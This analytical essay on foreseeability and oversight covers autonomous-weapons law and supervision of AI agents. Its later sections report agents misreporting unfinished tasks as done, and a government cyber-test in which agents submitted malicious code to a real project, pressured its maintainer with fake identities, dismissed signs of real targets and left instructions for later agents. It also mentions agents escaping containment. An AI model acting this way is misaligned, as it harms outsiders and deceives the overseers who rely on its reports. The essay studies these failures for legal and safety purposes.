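Civil courts apply the foreseeability test to harm that has already happened, whereas the law of war judges an attack by what the commander expected. An attack may therefore be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills 20 civilians. If the commander expects an attack to kill that many for a trivial military advantage, it is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode.

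This standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. In 1948, a US tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, over the devastation of northern Norway, because he had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him. This rule is hard to apply to an unpredictable weapon, because its user may have no expectation for a court to assess. A commander who launches such a weapon anyway should not be able to use surprise at the result as a defense.

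Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" resembles the civil test, but the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a weapon does not count as a subordinate. The doctrine therefore covers a colonel who lets a unit keep using a drone that the unit knows to be indiscriminate, but not a malfunction that nobody expected.

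Prosecutors could instead charge the person who ordered the attack, but the statute usually requires intent and knowledge. That person must mean to cause the result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a drone hits a civilian vehicle on 1% of its missions. An officer who orders one mission doesn't know that the drone will hit a civilian vehicle. A headquarters that orders 300 missions has a 95% chance of at least one such strike and should expect about three. These strikes are therefore more predictable at higher ranks, although a prosecutor would still have to show that this statistical knowledge counts as knowledge of a crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, a lower standard, in a case about the siege of Sarajevo.

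Reports from the field can change what a commander knows. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article, gives the example of a weapon that learns to attack snow-covered military trucks and then attacks a civilian truck under a white sheet. The commander may have had no reason to expect the first such strike, but after a report of one, continuing to use the weapon near civilian traffic would be much harder to defend. A victim's claim for compensation does not have to wait for a conviction, because Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, but it may be difficult to make the state pay.

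### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention has 128 parties and regulates different weapons in separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a future text. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In a network of sensors and weapons, that combination may change from one attack to the next. Testers might therefore examine every component but never test the combination used in an attack. This is a larger version of the problem on the Royal Majesty, where the receiver and autopilot were mismatched.

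The drafters changed their minds repeatedly about predictability. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the drafters had deleted a duty to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable" to those responsible for using them. By the summer, the draft again required predictability and banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. 한겨레21 reports that the final text contains neither provision.

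In the September debate, Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. A speaker from the University of Nottingham offered a usable definition of predictability as the ability to anticipate reliably how a weapon will behave and perform in foreseeable conditions of use. This definition is close to technical predictability, and frozen systems could meet it within narrow limits.

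Israel objected to the ban, arguing that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate civilian harm from the information available, but does not make predicting a weapon's effects a condition of using it. Israel is right that surprises in battle do not make an attack unlawful, but a reasonable estimate of the harm has to include an estimate of what the weapon will do. The US considered the ban redundant because another paragraph already required compliance with the law. Austria agreed that the ban restated existing obligations, but could not see why anyone would object to it for that reason.

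Some weaker safeguards remain. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair describes a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. States should also limit the types of target and how long and where the weapon operates, make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias. The drafters dropped a limit on the number of attacks, a ban on weapons substantially changing their own targets or mission limits without human approval, and a legal review of later modifications. The last two would have mattered most for weapons that keep learning.

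The wording on control also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) to "control and human judgement" in the final text. In the newer phrase, "human" may describe only the judgement. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and the harm acceptable, while control means being able to start, stop or change the attack. Article 57(2)(b) depends on both, because a person must recognise the problem and then be able to cancel the attack. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the new phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

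At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's parties decided to start developing rules based on these elements. The expert group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, when it must also recommend whether the rules should be binding. The parties left the word "negotiate" out of the decision. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

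The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a recommendation. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 to urge the parties to begin negotiations. The US and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Supporters could try to write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

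## Software agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent plans a task, divides it into steps and carries them out with tools such as email, web browsers and payment systems. Like an autonomous weapon, it may act long after the last human decision, and in ordinary office work one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions in a day. Most duties to intervene attach to a single event, such as a takeover request or a doubtful X-ray, but an agent's work often includes no such event to prompt a person to step in.

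### Too many steps to approve

Baum and colleagues give the example of a "secretary agent" that handles correspondence for a researcher who leads a group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. The researcher both deploys and operates it.

Suppose the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours, and each item takes five steps, such as reading a message, checking the calendar and sending a reply. If the researcher spent 30 seconds approving each of the 1,600 steps, she would need more than 13 hours. At one second each, she could finish in about 27 minutes, but she wouldn't have time to read them.

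She could instead look at the totals at the end of the week. Suppose the agent declined 12 of 20 meeting requests from students and 12 of 60 from everyone else. Each refusal had a sensible reason, because students tend to ask at short notice, when the calendar is already full. But the agent turned students away three times as often as other people, which she would never have wanted, and she learns this only after 12 students have gone without a meeting. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each time for a plausible reason, and she couldn't get it back.

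The researcher has to apply the intervention threshold to a whole week of refusals. No single refusal does much harm, so someone who applies the threshold to each one separately will never intervene.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a case of small decisions adding up. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for the drinks staff wanted, but it kept selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked, and the business lost money. An improved version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. A supervisor might have stopped Claude from giving away the PlayStation, but probably wouldn't have stopped any one of the discounts.

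### How developers supervise agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise agents every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. They asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

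Before assigning a task, developers set permissions and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. Some spent a long time on this, while others kept the default settings. The developers then planned the work with the agent, often dividing it into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and they discussed reviewing the code afterwards more than any other step.

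Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers seldom watched agents work because the agents finished small tasks quickly. Watching also had limited value. One developer said that an agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time and sounded just as confident as when they were right. Another couldn't correct an agent halfway through a task and had to stop it and start again.

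Reviewing finished code was difficult too. There was a lot of it, the developers hadn't written it, and every correction meant reading it again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of serious software. Others relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
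- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Relying on tests is reasonable when the tests are good and mistakes do little harm. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the tests catch 90 of them, about 1% of the changes that pass are still faulty. That may be fine for a prototype but not for a payment system. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is much riskier, because the developer is least able to notice mistakes there. One participant gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agents trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

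The study describes what some supervisors do but doesn't measure how common it is. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were regular users who gave agents fairly small tasks. People who have less experience, or whose agents work for hours, probably rely on shortcuts even more. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is fair to the developers, but the unread code is still just as risky.

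### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues want to move much of the supervisor's work to the time before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The supervisor writes an agenda with four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, it might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes, and which come first | Keep the calendar workable, and put students ahead of journalists |
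| Permissions | Decline unsolicited media requests, but never send out unpublished work |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't settle | The researcher's commitment to her students, and her group's good name |
| Escalation conditions | Ask before declining a third student request in one week |

The agent then works alone within the agenda. Afterwards, the researcher inspects the record, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. She may discover that she never told the agent to put students first because it seemed too obvious. A human assistant would have picked this up from colleagues, but she has to write it down for an agent. She can't write down everything, so the proposal depends on repeated revision. For example, the permission to decline media requests should lapse if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator, but few people would think of that exception in advance.

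With the escalation condition in the table, the agent could turn away only two students before asking the researcher. The researcher would answer ten questions that week, taking five minutes in total at 30 seconds each. This is far less work than approving every step, and it limits the harm before the week is over.

The manuscript needs a stricter control, because a single leak does the damage. Telling the agent not to share it may not be enough, since agents sometimes ignore instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around the agent should make forbidden acts impossible. For example, an agent that only summarises email should be able to read messages but not send or delete them. The secretary agent has to send messages, but its email program could block any attachment from the folder of unpublished work.

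The escalation condition works only if the researcher has some idea of what might go wrong, as the operator of Robot A does at the marked crossing. Blocking attachments doesn't require her to know when or why the agent would send one, so a block would also help with a system like Robot B, whose failures have no known pattern.

The agenda also helps establish who failed. If the researcher never mentioned students, or never read the record, she failed. If she gave a clear instruction and the system couldn't follow it, the designer is responsible. If both did their jobs well and a student still suffered, the researcher isn't at fault, but she owes the student an explanation.

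### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that anticipatory oversight could become mere paperwork, with a company writing an agenda and filing records but controlling nothing. Baum and colleagues accept this risk, but reply that their conditions make a pretence easier to detect, even if they can't rule it out. An auditor could check, for instance, whether the agenda ever changed. If the agent had turned away a dozen students a week for two months and nobody had revised anything, the auditor could conclude that nobody had been reading the record.

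Another objection is that it is a matter of luck whether an agenda covers the cases that arise, so a harmless gap may look like carelessness afterwards. The reply is that the supervisor must explain the gap either way, but deserves blame only if she should reasonably have anticipated it.

Inspection also takes time that supervisors may not have. The secretary agent handles 1,600 items a week. If it mishandles 16 of them and the researcher reads 50 at random, she has only a 40% chance of seeing any of the mistakes. Better tools could direct her to unusual patterns, and her employer could give her the time. The people affected must also be able to complain, but a student can't easily do that without knowing that an agent sent the refusal. Baum and colleagues treat all this as a precondition that their account cannot guarantee. That is a large concession, because the developers' shortcuts suggest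 that busy people will skim the agent's records too.

The account also includes only cases where one person supervises one or more agents. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, or several people who share the supervision.

Existing agents may not meet these conditions. Baum and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, which would make the record misleading. Baum and colleagues would delay the use of high-risk agents that can't meet the conditions rather than relax the standard. This is sensible for an agent that decides who gets a loan, but a secretary agent with narrow permissions could reasonably start sooner.

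### Two readings of Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers an agent only if its use counts as high-risk. That includes agents that screen job applicants, but usually not ordinary coding or secretarial agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that designers of agents can comply. In their view, the article depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing in real time and to halt or reverse it. Somebody must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when the agent keeps meeting new situations. Returning to an earlier state works for a damaged file but not for an email that someone has already read. They also point out that the Act requires designers to specify oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may not know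 enough about the model to explain its limits.

Nannini and colleagues read the article as demanding but workable. Oversight only has to be appropriate and proportionate, so a person need not approve every act beforehand. The article's requirements depend on the risk that remains after other precautions. If an irreversible act would leave an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards is not enough. The designer should then build in a confirmation step before the act, an undo function where possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. While one step awaits confirmation, the agent can continue with any work that doesn't depend on it.

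Asking a person to confirm each serious act works well when such acts are rare. If the secretary agent asked about 16 attachments a day, the researcher could deal with them in eight minutes. It works badly for a recruitment agent that rejects 400 applicants a day, because a reviewer who spent three minutes on each would need 20 hours. A company with one reviewer would get rushed approvals. It could instead delay the rejection letters, check a sample of the rejections and let applicants ask for a second look.

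The two readings overlap, since Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They warn that training may reward an agent for evading oversight, which is another reason to place the controls outside the model. Their reading suits agents whose serious acts are few and easy for software to recognise. Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts are more persuasive for agents with open internet access, because nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do.

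### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, gave agents this kind of access in July 2026. It was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the designers' filters against misuse in order to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) give these figures:

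| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised acts | Unauthorised acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Some of these people had no part in the test and had never agreed to supervise the agents.

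Nobody at AISI was watching the agents as they worked. The unauthorised acts began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

OpenAI stated in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that takes two steps a second could still take 70 more steps in that time, but a 35-second delay is much better than an hour. A fast stop helps only if a person or software is monitoring the agent, so it would have made little difference in July, when up to three days passed before anyone knew there was something to halt.

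### Who could have foreseen it

AISI says it did not anticipate agents using the internet against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not clearly been necessary before. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

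AISI could have foreseen the general problem, since it observes in its own report that agents explore routes their operators did not intend. The specific conduct was harder to foresee, because AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. But it didn't need to imagine fake identities to see a reason for restricting internet access or monitoring the runs. The House of Lords reasoned the same way about the Edinburgh manhole.

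Experts disagreed about how far to criticise the test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, called it "good science and reasonable practice", although he also pointed out that it lacked purpose-built monitoring. These views are compatible, because the test could have been worthwhile even if it lacked an obvious precaution.

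Anthropic, the designer, had more warning than the tester. After other incidents in which its models acted on the real internet, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. It therefore knew about this kind of behaviour, though not necessarily how serious it could become, and anyone who had read the cards could have known too.

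Later experiments make it harder to treat the July test as an isolated case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A supervisor therefore can't rely on an agent's answers about harm to predict its actions.

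Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. The five other models took no unauthorised action in July, but that is only weak evidence against this finding. By the 3/n rule, 44 runs without an unauthorised act are compatible with a true rate of almost 7%, even if the five models are equally safe and the runs were independent. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

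### Negligence after the published incidents

Published incidents change what a reasonable designer, tester or user should expect. In addition to the AISI test, there are incidents at three companies. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, and that errors connected tests at Anthropic and Meta to the internet. Meta's model then exploited a weakness at another company. A designer or professional tester who now gives a powerful agent open internet access without monitoring it can hardly claim surprise if it harms an outsider. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

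Ordinary users have a better excuse for not foreseeing such conduct, because AISI says that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested and that there is no clear sign of similar conduct outside tests. A shopkeeper who uses an agent with its normal safeguards to update a website could fairly say she did not expect it to invent people and deceive a stranger, but she would find it harder to say she never expected it to exceed her instructions.

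Whether a harm was foreseeable will depend largely on how broadly a court describes it. Few users would have foreseen an agent "deceiving a software maintainer with fake identities", but many should have foreseen it "misusing the access that the user gave it". The broader description is better here because the main precaution is the same in both cases, namely giving the agent no more access than the task needs.

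Failing to prevent a foreseeable loss is negligent only if the missing precaution was worth its cost. Suppose an agent with open internet access has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a €1 million loss, which is an expected loss of €2,000 a year. Restricting the agent to a short list of approved sites costs €500 a year and prevents 90% of that expected loss, or €1,800, while paying someone to read every step costs €50,000. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, the user is negligent for skipping the restriction but not for failing to read every step.

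The designer has a greater duty than the user because it can learn from incidents across all its customers and can make restricted access the default. If the designer ships an agent with unrestricted access and a user leaves the setting unchanged, both may be at fault.

The injured person must also find out whose agent it was. The agent in the July test used false names and a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform hosting the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted. A less candid deployer might have said nothing, and the maintainer would not have known whom to sue.
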